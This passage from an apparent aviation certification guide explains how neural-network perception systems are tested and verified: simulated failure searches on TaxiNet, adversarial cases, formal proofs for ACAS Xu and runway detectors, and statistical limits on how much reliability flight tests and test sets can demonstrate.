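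### Searching for failures in simulation

Testing a model on a disturbed image shows how it responds at one moment, but in an aircraft the model's errors affect where the aircraft goes and therefore what the camera records next. A simulator can include this feedback loop. Engineers define the conditions that may vary, and software simulates the whole system under many combinations of them to find runs that break a requirement.

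In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that follows the centreline of a runway. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A conventional controller then steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. It did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know in advance where to expect gaps.

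The researchers used the VerifAI toolkit to choose the conditions and the flight simulator X-Plane to render the images and move the aircraft. They varied the starting position and angle, the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the amount of rain, and the clouds, with six settings. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30° off its direction. Because these starts were difficult, the researchers relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line, and then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

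In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement in only 55.2%, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. VerifAI also recorded a margin for each run, positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. When the researchers plotted the margin against each condition, they found three main patterns:

- TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
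- Around 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, it veered off completely. Another runway crosses there, and the markings disappear at the intersection.
- On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated, although the runway was bright and easy to see.

The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow caused the afternoon fluctuations, they repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then always met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller.

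They then retrained the network with the same number of images as before:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of the same conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

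Most of the improvement came from more varied images, before the researchers targeted any particular failure. The added variety removed the problems with time of day and clouds but not the one at the intersection. The extra images helped there, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line, and performance on the rest of the runway got worse. In another experiment, the researchers added 20% more images, all from the intersection, and continued training the network from the second row of the table. Its success rate fell from 82% to 73%, whereas adding the same number of varied images raised it to 85%.

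Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so VerifAI can also steer the search. One method gradually shifts the sampling towards conditions that have caused failures. After about 1,200 runs with a retrained network, this method was choosing roughly 79% of starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, around the intersection.

A success rate of 86% is far too low for a safety-critical system, as Fremont and colleagues say, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. None of the figures in the table is an estimate of how often the system would fail in service, because few aircraft begin to taxi 8 metres off the line at a sharp angle. The researchers also trained and tested the new networks on images from the same simulator, so the gains may be smaller with a real camera. The search could not find failures in conditions it did not vary, such as dirt on the lens or snow.

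### Adversarial test cases

To make an adversarial test case, engineers usually calculate which way each pixel should change to increase the model's error most. A person may see no difference in the picture, but many tiny changes can add up to a large error.

A simplified model shows how much small pixel changes can add up. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, all weights have the same size w, and every pixel may change by ε. If each change pushes the output in the same direction, the output moves by n × w × ε. If the changes are random and independent, as with sensor noise, most of them cancel, and the output typically moves by about √n × w × ε. The adversarial change is therefore √n times as effective, which is about 887 times for an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colours. Real networks are not simple sums, but the example explains why a network can withstand a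 lot of random noise and still fail under a much smaller designed change.

Such a case proves that a failure exists close to an ordinary image, but the camera may never record the image that triggers it. The chance that sensor noise will form the harmful pattern is usually negligible for safety purposes. Fremont and colleagues contrast this with their own results, where failures came from conditions such as an aircraft's shadow, which falls across the picture on any clear afternoon.

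The low probability of the pattern occurring by chance does not protect against an attacker, who would look for it deliberately. An applicant's security assessment should therefore cover whether an attacker could alter the camera signal or place something in view, whether the crew would notice, and how the camera and its data links are protected.

Adversarial cases can still help a safety assessor. They show how far the output can move within a chosen range of disturbances, which random tests tend to underestimate. An engineer can also limit the search to changes that could occur naturally, such as a different sun angle or exposure, and any failure found that way belongs in the safety case. Small errors may accumulate as an aircraft moves. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier work that found sequences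 of image noise that could steer a taxiing aircraft off the runway. Even if a search finds no adversarial case, a better search might find one.

### What a formal proof establishes

Testing cannot show that no errors remain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that the software standard DO-178C makes this point and treats testing as only one part of verification. Formal verification aims at the missing guarantee. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, it tries to prove:

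for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

The set X may contain infinitely many inputs, so the software cannot try them one by one. It calculates limits on what each layer of the network can produce. A small invented network shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are the brightness of two pixels. Each of its two neurons computes a sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

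h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂

The measured brightness values are 0.5 and 0.2, and each may be wrong by up to 0.1. So x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The output y must stay between 0.1 and 0.7.

1. The smallest possible h₁ is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the largest is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.
2. The smallest possible h₂ is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both neurons' sums are always positive here, so ReLU changes nothing.
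3. The smallest y allowed by these limits is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the largest is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The range from 0 to 0.8 is wider than the requirement allows, so the proof fails even though the network meets the requirement. Because x₁ cancels out, y is always 2 × x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The interval method gives a wider range because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both contain x₁.

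Splitting the range of x₁ in two solves this. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the same steps give h₁ between 0.5 and 0.8, h₂ between 0.1 and 0.4, and y between 0.1 and 0.7. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, y again lies between 0.1 and 0.7. The two halves cover every permitted input, so the requirement is proved.

Verification software works in much the same way but calculates tighter limits. It can end with a proof, with an input that breaks the requirement, or without an answer because time ran out or the limits were too loose. An assessor should not count the lack of an answer as a failure of the network. In a large network, the number of splits can grow enormously because each neuron may either pass its sum on or return zero.

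### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers developed many of these methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It receives measurements such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, so it is not a perception model. The original design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which researchers replaced with 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to either side.

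*Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver of that name and used it to check ten properties of these networks. For two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead, the solver proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict". It also found an input for which one network's advice contradicted the original table. It ran out of time on one property, which remained undecided. The researchers monitored the rounding errors from the solver's ordinary computer arithmetic, but could not guarantee that none had affected a result.

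These properties concern a single piece of advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft would avoid each other. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that followed every command at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They defined a near collision as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and divided all such cases into groups. From each group they worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only earlier positions in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. If such a path reached back beyond the system's range of about ten nautical miles, the networks could steer the drone from a safe distance into a near collision.

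They found such paths within a minute and confirmed them on the original networks. In one case, a fast intruder was catching up from behind and the drone was already moving out of the way, but the system turned the drone back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction.

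The proofs from 2017 remain valid despite these failures. The network can always order a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, but the turn may come too late for a slow drone, or the next advice may reverse it. Proving that the network always orders the turn covers only a single run of the network, known as open-loop, while safety depends on the closed loop of network, aircraft and traffic over many seconds. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about TaxiNet. TaxiNet's developers had scaled the network's outputs to stay within a safe range, but the aircraft could still reach an unsafe position.

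Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions, for a version of the system that rounds its measurements to a grid before the networks run. One proof covers drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Another covers a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. But they also found that the original networks allowed a near collision at 964 feet per second, just below the range in the first proof.

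Random simulation would probably have missed that case. The researchers ran 150 million random encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking, and only about seven ended in a near collision. The fastest drone in any of those failures flew at 343 feet per second. Working backwards was so effective partly because a few numbers describe an encounter, so its possible states can be listed. Nobody can do this for a camera image.

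### Why proofs for camera networks have been local

A proof requires an exactly defined set of inputs. Katz and colleagues point out that for a taxiing network, this would mean defining every image that looks like a runway. Researchers have therefore mostly proved local properties. They take one image and prove that the output stays acceptable for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount δ.

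Cohen and colleagues tested a small runway detector on 40 synthetic LARD images of one airport in Reykjavík in clear weather, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. They used existing software to calculate how far each edge of the predicted box could move, then calculated the lowest intersection over union (IoU) that those movements allowed. They counted a box as certified if that IoU was at least 0.5.

They certified 97.2% of the boxes for noise of up to 0.0004 per pixel, but only 27.8% for noise of up to 0.0008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step of an ordinary 256-level camera is about 0.004. The proofs therefore cover noise well below one step, and real sensor noise is probably larger. For brightness, they certified 66.7% of the boxes for changes of up to 0.008, or about two steps. A brightness change is the same across the whole image, so the software has to handle one unknown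 instead of nearly 200,000.

The share of boxes certified depended heavily on the method of calculation. For the same network and images, with noise of 0.0004, simple interval arithmetic on the IoU certified 25.0% of the boxes, while exact limits on the IoU certified 97.2%. An applicant who reports a low certified share should therefore say how many images have a confirmed failure and how many remain undecided.

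The researchers also compared their result with earlier proofs by Kouvaros and colleagues for a network that finds key points on a runway, a type that could follow the detector in a landing system. All the tested detector boxes withstood noise of 0.0002, but the key-point network had a full guarantee only up to 0.00000001. A combined guarantee can be no stronger than that of the weaker network. Even then, an IoU of 0.5 does not ensure that the box contains all four corners of the runway.

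### Wider proofs with physical parameters

Increasing δ does not help much. If the camera turns slightly, a pixel at the runway's edge may change from dark to bright, so δ must be large for the set to include the new image. The set then also contains countless images that no camera could record, and the network will fail on some of them. A better set contains only the images that a physical change can produce.

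*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026), from Safe Intelligence and the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, defines such a set for camera movements. A runway is nearly flat, so when the camera moves, the researchers can use geometry to trace each pixel of the new image back to a point in the original. They calculate how each pixel's brightness varies with, for example, the camera's yaw angle, and enclose that curve between straight line segments. The verification software then has to handle one angle instead of thousands of independent pixels.

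They tried this on a network that only decides whether a runway is visible, to help the pilot choose between landing and going around. They trained it on LARD images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, a size the verification software could handle. It classified 594 of 656 ordinary test images correctly. But they could certify only 16% of the images they checked for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of 1°. If the picture spanned 60°, turning the camera by 1° would shift it by only about half a pixel. Training with rotations of up to 10° had not made the network provably stable.

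The applicant has no guarantee for the other 84% or 99% of images. The network does not necessarily fail on them, because the limits on the pixels are wider than their true values. The method also assumes that nothing hides the runway as the camera moves, and it does not cover changes in weather.

A generative image model can extend a proof from single images to a whole manoeuvre. Katz and colleagues trained one network to draw the view from a taxiing aircraft. Its inputs are the distance from the centreline, the heading error and two numbers that represent other variation, such as which part of a centreline dash is visible. They connected its output to the network that estimates the aircraft's position for steering. The combined network has four inputs instead of an image, so they could use proof methods designed for systems like ACAS Xu.

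They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of steering commands for each one, and used these ranges to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position between the edges, provided its heading error is reasonably small. If its initial heading error is less than 10°, it also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

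To make this calculation possible, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, or from 216,000 values to 128. The guarantee also holds only for images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the paper leaves other weather and times of day for later work. The proof therefore does not cover the intersections and changing light that caused problems for TaxiNet in the earlier simulations.

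Katz and colleagues checked the generator by finding the most similar image it could produce for each training image. This test is useful, but it cannot reveal a condition that is missing from the training images too. They also excluded the extreme values of the two extra inputs, because these often produced images with artefacts. An assessor would want to know whether this removed any real views.

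Newer image models make it easier to see which conditions a proof covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a model that generates exactly one image for each position, which simplifies the proof but leaves out changes in light and weather at the same position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses an image model whose inputs have a physical meaning, such as lighting. A proof over a range of these inputs covers a stated range of conditions, which an assessor can compare with the ODD.

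For aircraft taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues showed only that their image model reproduces images more faithfully than earlier generators. They tested the proofs on a car's emergency braking. With an existing image generator, they settled every part of the problem, including the 38% that the best previous method had left open. On a harder version with colour images and their own image model, they settled more than 80%. The settled parts include starting conditions from which the car fails as well as those proved safe, so these figures do not measure the car's safety.

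To use such a proof for a landing system, an applicant would also have to validate the image model. Average similarity to new images would not be enough, because a model can reproduce thousands of ordinary approaches well and still render low-sun glare too weakly. A proof that nominally covered low sun would then not apply to the images that the aircraft's camera records in those conditions.

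## How much reliability a test result can establish

An assessor wants to know how many dangerous failures to expect per flight hour, but a test set gives only the share of images on which the network is wrong. The two numbers can differ by many orders of magnitude, and converting one to the other requires facts that a test on single images does not measure, such as how long an error lasts.

### From errors per image to failures per flight hour

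In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, gave the simplest conversion. They assumed that every input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, whatever happened on the inputs before it. If a system processes K inputs per hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is:

1 − (1 − p)^(K × t) ≈ K × t × p

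The two NASA researchers applied this to a control system that handles ten inputs per second and whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. The system processes 360,000 inputs during the flight, so the probability of failure on each one must be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A camera network that processes ten images per second and is allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours, the usual limit for a Major failure, could make only one error in 3.6 billion images. A runway detector that misses the runway in one image out of a hundred has an error rate far above that limit.

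This comparison is too strict, because harm usually results from a run of misses rather than a single wrong image. Suppose a traffic detector processes ten images per second, misses a visible aircraft in 2% of them, and becomes dangerous after ten consecutive misses. If the misses were independent, such runs would begin at a rate of about 0.02¹⁰ per image, or 4 × 10⁻¹³ per hour with an aircraft in view.

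Real misses come in clusters because consecutive images show the same small aircraft against the same cloud. Suppose a detector misses 2% of images overall, but has a 90% chance of missing the next image after each miss. A run of misses then starts in 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2% of images, and each run has a 0.9⁹, or 39%, chance of lasting at least ten images. At ten images per second, this gives about 28 of these dangerous runs per hour with an aircraft in view. On a test set of single images, this detector would have the same score as one that misses 2% of images independently.

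*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a system by its overall probability of failure and its probability of failing again straight after a failure. A team can estimate the second probability only from unbroken sequences of images, so a test set of isolated frames is not enough. The second probability also varies with conditions, and in haze it may be much closer to 100%.

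*The missing link* (2021) addresses the same step for automated cars. It sets a limit on hazardous sequences of errors, breaks these down into patterns of single-frame errors, and calls for an explicit formula linking the two probabilities. The formula may differ between driving conditions. In one example, a network repeatedly puts an oncoming car in slightly the wrong place, so the car's speed appears wrong and the automated vehicle may turn left in front of it. Similarly, a traffic detector could detect a closing aircraft in every image and still make it seem harmless.

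The tracker between the network and the display changes the error rate again. For example, a tracker might show an aircraft after three detections in five images and drop it after ten misses. This removes most isolated false alarms and bridges short gaps. But if the network misidentifies a reflection as an aircraft in every image, the tracker will show it and keep showing it for a second after the reflection has gone. Failures should therefore be counted at the tracker's output. Cima and colleagues treat this integration as a separate safety-assessment topic that includes classifying errors and measuring uncertainty.

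The last step is to estimate how often an error is dangerous. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates a car's failure rate from two types of perception error. It multiplies the rate of each type by the probability of a traffic situation in which that error is dangerous, then adds the results. The multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. In an aircraft they may not be, since haze makes the detector more likely to miss traffic and the pilot less likely to see it. The team can reduce this problem by calculating the rate separately for clear air and haze, then weighting each result by how often that condition occurs.

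### What failure-free hours show

A team can avoid most of these steps by flying the complete system and counting its failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). As with a slice that has no misses, setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

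The same rule applies to n independent trials, where the limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. A helicopter traffic detector based on Daedalean's technology has been flight-tested for more than 1,200 hours. If there were no failures in 1,200 hours, the limit would be 3 / 1,200 = 0.0025 failures per hour, or one in 400 hours. The table shows how much failure-free testing lower limits require.

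| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 11 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

These are the shortest possible tests because they assume no failures. A single failure in T hours raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the team would need 474,000 hours instead of 300,000 to support a claim of at most one failure in 100,000 hours. A system that only just meets the requirement will probably fail the test. At a true rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance of 300,000 hours without a failure is 5%. At 10⁻⁶ it is 74%, so in practice the system has to be about ten times better than the claim to have a good chance of passing.

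The calculation assumes that the test flights resemble normal operation and that somebody notices every failure. The second condition is hard to meet for a traffic detector. If neither the detector nor the crew sees a glider without a transponder, nobody records a miss, and the hour counts as failure-free. The team needs another record of the traffic, such as one made by carefully reviewing the video afterwards.

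The test hours also count only for the version of the model that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be another long period without failures. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so the problem is at least as serious for these models. If the system only feeds a display, its output does not steer the aircraft, so the team can test the new version on recordings of earlier flights instead of repeating them, as long as those recordings did not guide the repair.

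### Why tests cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional software, but their argument does not depend on how the software works. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, the average wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours. One test unit would need 1.1 million years, and 10,000 units running side by side would need 114 years.

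They then examined whether a team could reach the target sooner by removing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

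Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failure, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

Butler and Finelli did find one kind of system that a team could test to this level. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. A perception team can also run recorded video faster than real time, but this does not help much because the team is limited by how many independent approaches and encounters it can collect.

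Littlewood and Strigini approached the question through Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior belief with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after T hours without failure is:

T / (T + t)

After 1,200 failure-free hours, this observer should expect an even chance of another 1,200 hours without failure and a 1.2% chance of another 100,000. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion failure-free hours. Someone who starts with strong confidence can claim more, but most of the claim comes from that initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a team tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median life of a million hours, it must more or less believe that figure before testing starts.

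A good record with earlier projects does not justify such a belief by itself. If a development method has succeeded on all n projects so far, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes this is about 92%. They add that the next project may differ from the previous ones in ways nobody knows how to measure. The objection is stronger for learned perception, which has few completed projects of any kind.

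By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, the 10⁻⁹ target corresponds to roughly a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They conclude that nobody can demonstrate that complex software meets it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can still be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He also warns that standards therefore leave out such measurement, so developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

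### Redundancy

Engineers routinely build reliable hardware from less reliable parts by duplicating them. Suppose three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system would fail about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour.

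Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the next version is more likely to fail too. This applies equally to images, so two networks trained by separate teams will both perform poorly with a low sun ahead.

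Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit. If each of two detectors fails with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two detectors each fail on one image in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both would fail on the same image once in 100 million images. A correlation of 0.01 between their failures makes joint failures about 100 times more frequent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) calculates how many test frames a carmaker would need for subsystems with weakly correlated errors. In the most favourable case, two subsystems need 36.9 billion frames, or about a million hours of video at ten frames per second. Three subsystems need 5 billion frames in the most favourable case, but the assumptions behind that case are questionable.

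A simpler second channel may help more than a second network. According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, an assessor usually cannot know a system's true failure probability, but the architecture can simplify the assessor's calculation. Suppose one channel is complex and fails on one demand in 1,000, while the other is so simple that there is a 99% chance it contains no dangerous fault. The chance that both fail on a demand is at most 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100, or 1 in 100,000. The assessor does not have to assume that the channels fail on different inputs, because a fault-free channel never fails. A suitable second channel is hard to find for a runway detector because no simple program can recognise a runway, although one might check whether the calculated position is plausible.

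### Conservative Bayesian inference

If a strong claim rests mostly on prior belief, assessors need a disciplined way to use that belief. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains an alternative, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the assessor as "being as critical as they can be" of the software.

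An illustrative case shows how this works. The requirement is at most 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Before any flight tests, the design evidence gives the assessor 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁶. The most pessimistic prior puts this 90% at exactly 10⁻⁶ and the remaining 10% just above 10⁻⁵, where failures are still rare enough to escape a test. After T hours without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least:

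0.9 × e^(−0.000001 × T) / (0.9 × e^(−0.000001 × T) + 0.1 × e^(−0.00001 × T))

With a starting confidence of 90%, reaching 95% takes about 83,000 flight hours, compared with 300,000 without prior evidence. With a starting confidence of 80%, it takes 173,000 hours. At 50%, it takes 327,000, so the prior evidence saves no time. The first 1,200 hours raise confidence only from 90% to 90.1%, so an assessor should spend more effort examining the basis for the 90% than the flight log.

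If the prior allows a failure rate of exactly zero, a single failure has a drastic effect. The most pessimistic version of the prior puts all the favourable 90% at zero, and one observed failure rules that rate out. Earlier versions of the method covered only failure-free tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* extends it to tests with failures, because AI systems do fail in operation. In this example, the assessor could avoid losing the entire favourable 90% by also stating the lowest failure rate that seems achievable.

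Later work by Salako and Zhao drops the assumption that successive tests are independent and lets the assessor state how likely it is that one failure makes the next more probable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews methods for carrying evidence over from an earlier version of a system to a changed one, if there is reason to think the change was an improvement. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a carmaker starts with limited use and expands it as safe operation accumulates, and cites work identifying cases where no feasible amount of road testing would show the desired reliability.

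### Claiming less

Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Developers could lower the required reliability to a level that tests can establish, or stop trying to measure reliability. Restricting learned perception to less critical functions is a form of the first option. If a function is allowed 10⁻³ failures per hour, 3,000 failure-free hours of testing are enough.

The designer can also state the reliability claim per encounter instead of per flight hour. Suppose a safety assessment allows one undetected close encounter in 100,000 flight hours, and close encounters happen once in 1,000 hours. The detector can then miss at most one encounter in 100. To show this at 95% confidence, the team needs 299 independent encounters without a miss, which it can stage with a second aircraft instead of waiting about 300,000 flight hours. These figures are illustrative, but the same approach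 can reduce the flight hours needed to test any function whose failures matter only in rare situations.

The saving depends on knowing how often encounters occur and on making the staged ones realistic. Three hundred passes by the same aircraft on clear mornings would provide little evidence that the system can detect a white glider in front of a cloud. Staging encounters also doesn't reduce the hours needed to measure false alarms, because these occur when there is nothing to detect.

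### Bounds calculated from the training data

For the generalisation bound that EASA's objective LM-04 requires, statistical learning theory offers formulas that apply before anyone tests the network. EASA gives one based on the VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The VC dimension d is the largest number of examples that a family of models can sort into two classes in every possible way, so it measures how much the models can memorise. With n training images and a probability δ that the bound is wrong:

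gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

For a VC dimension of one million, 100 million training images and a δ of 5%, the gap between a network's error rates on training images and new ones can be up to about 0.23. A network that is wrong on 1% of its training images could be wrong on up to 24% of new ones. Reducing the maximum gap to 0.01 would take about 124 billion images. A VC dimension of one million is modest for a neural network, because the dimension can grow roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers.

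The result is so loose because it has to hold for every network in the family, including any that only memorised the training images. It does not depend on what the trained network does.

The MLEAP Consortium tried newer bounds, some of which use the trained weights. It could calculate four of them for all three of its aviation tasks.

| Task | Weights in the network | Bounds before training | Bounds after training |
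|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in photographs | About 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing air traffic speech | About 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | About 13,000 | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 15 rules nothing out. The consortium estimates that useful bounds for the two large networks would take more than a billion training examples. It also had to approximate the structure of these networks with simpler ones to calculate any bound.

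The ACAS Xu bounds are tight because each small network was trained on over 13 million examples, but they do not show that the advice is correct. The network assigns each manoeuvre a cost and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest cost, and two costs may differ by only 1%. The consortium warns that errors above 0.2% could therefore change which manoeuvre is chosen, even though the average error would look very small.

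MLEAP also found that some generalisation bounds based on the size of the weights improve as the network's performance on new data gets worse. The consortium recommends adding statistical tests, simulations and a study of the remaining errors, because experts cannot judge whether a 5% error rate is acceptable without knowing where the errors occur. When it trained its lightning-strike detector further on altered copies of images, recall fell from 50% to 46.2%, but the test set contained only 13 strikes, so the drop is equivalent to about half a strike.

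Researchers have since calculated tighter limits, mainly for small networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that an ACAS Xu network breaks a safety property when its inputs follow a given distribution. Its bounds are mostly tighter than those of an earlier tool, ProbStar, and a third method timed out on every case. An assessor would still need to know the true distribution of encounters.

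*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a sampling method that also works on large networks. The method makes many random small changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often the confidence would cross a failure threshold. An extended version averages the results over many inputs and adds an error margin. On ACAS Xu networks, the estimates differed from exact values by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

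The method suits questions about stability better than claims about failures per flight hour. It averages only over inputs that the network classifies correctly before they are changed, so it leaves out ordinary errors. It also assumes a normal distribution, which Levy and Perl acknowledge does not hold for every kind of data. A good fit to a few thousand samples is weak evidence about events that happen once in a million.

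### Bounds calculated from the test set

The bound EASA suggests for now comes from the test results, and its simplest form is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent test images, the error rate on the test set differs from the true error rate by no more than the following amount, except with probability δ:

gap ≤ √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

With 10,000 test images and a δ of 5%, the gap is about 0.014. If the network is wrong on 2% of the test images, its true error rate is at most 3.4%, with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't include the number of weights because the team fixed the network before opening the test set, so the bound only has to hold for that network, not for every network that training might have produced. This bound is usable with 10,000 images, far fewer than the 100 million used in the VC result.

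Hoeffding's inequality is rather cautious because it allows for the widest possible spread in the results. For 200 errors in 10,000 images, an exact binomial calculation gives a range of about 1.7% to 2.3%. If there are no errors in those 10,000 images, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 0.03%. An applicant with a low error rate should use one of these two methods instead. All three methods give errors per image, which the team still has to convert to errors per flight hour.

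Hoeffding's formula requires independent images, and successive frames are not independent. Dario and colleagues found images of the same runway so similar that they kept each runway entirely in either the training or the validation set. Their 1,458 validation images came from five runways. The formula gives a gap of 0.036 for 1,458 independent images. If each runway counts as one result, the gap is 0.61, and the test establishes almost nothing about other runways. It is better to score whole approaches at many airports, using the tracker's output, and apply the formula to those scores. The result is also closer to the claim the assessor wants.

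The test set must also be unused. If a team fixes 20 candidate networks in advance, tests them all and picks the best, it can correct for the selection by replacing 2/δ with 40/δ, which widens the gap from 0.014 to 0.018. No correction this simple works if the team changes the network in response to the results. Cima and colleagues accept testing several models on one set only if it is carefully controlled.

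Finally, the test images must follow the same distribution as the images in operation. More data cannot make up for a difference between the two distributions. A million independent images from summer flights would narrow the gap to about 0.0014, but only for summer flights.

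## What changes in weather, light and traffic density do to the evidence

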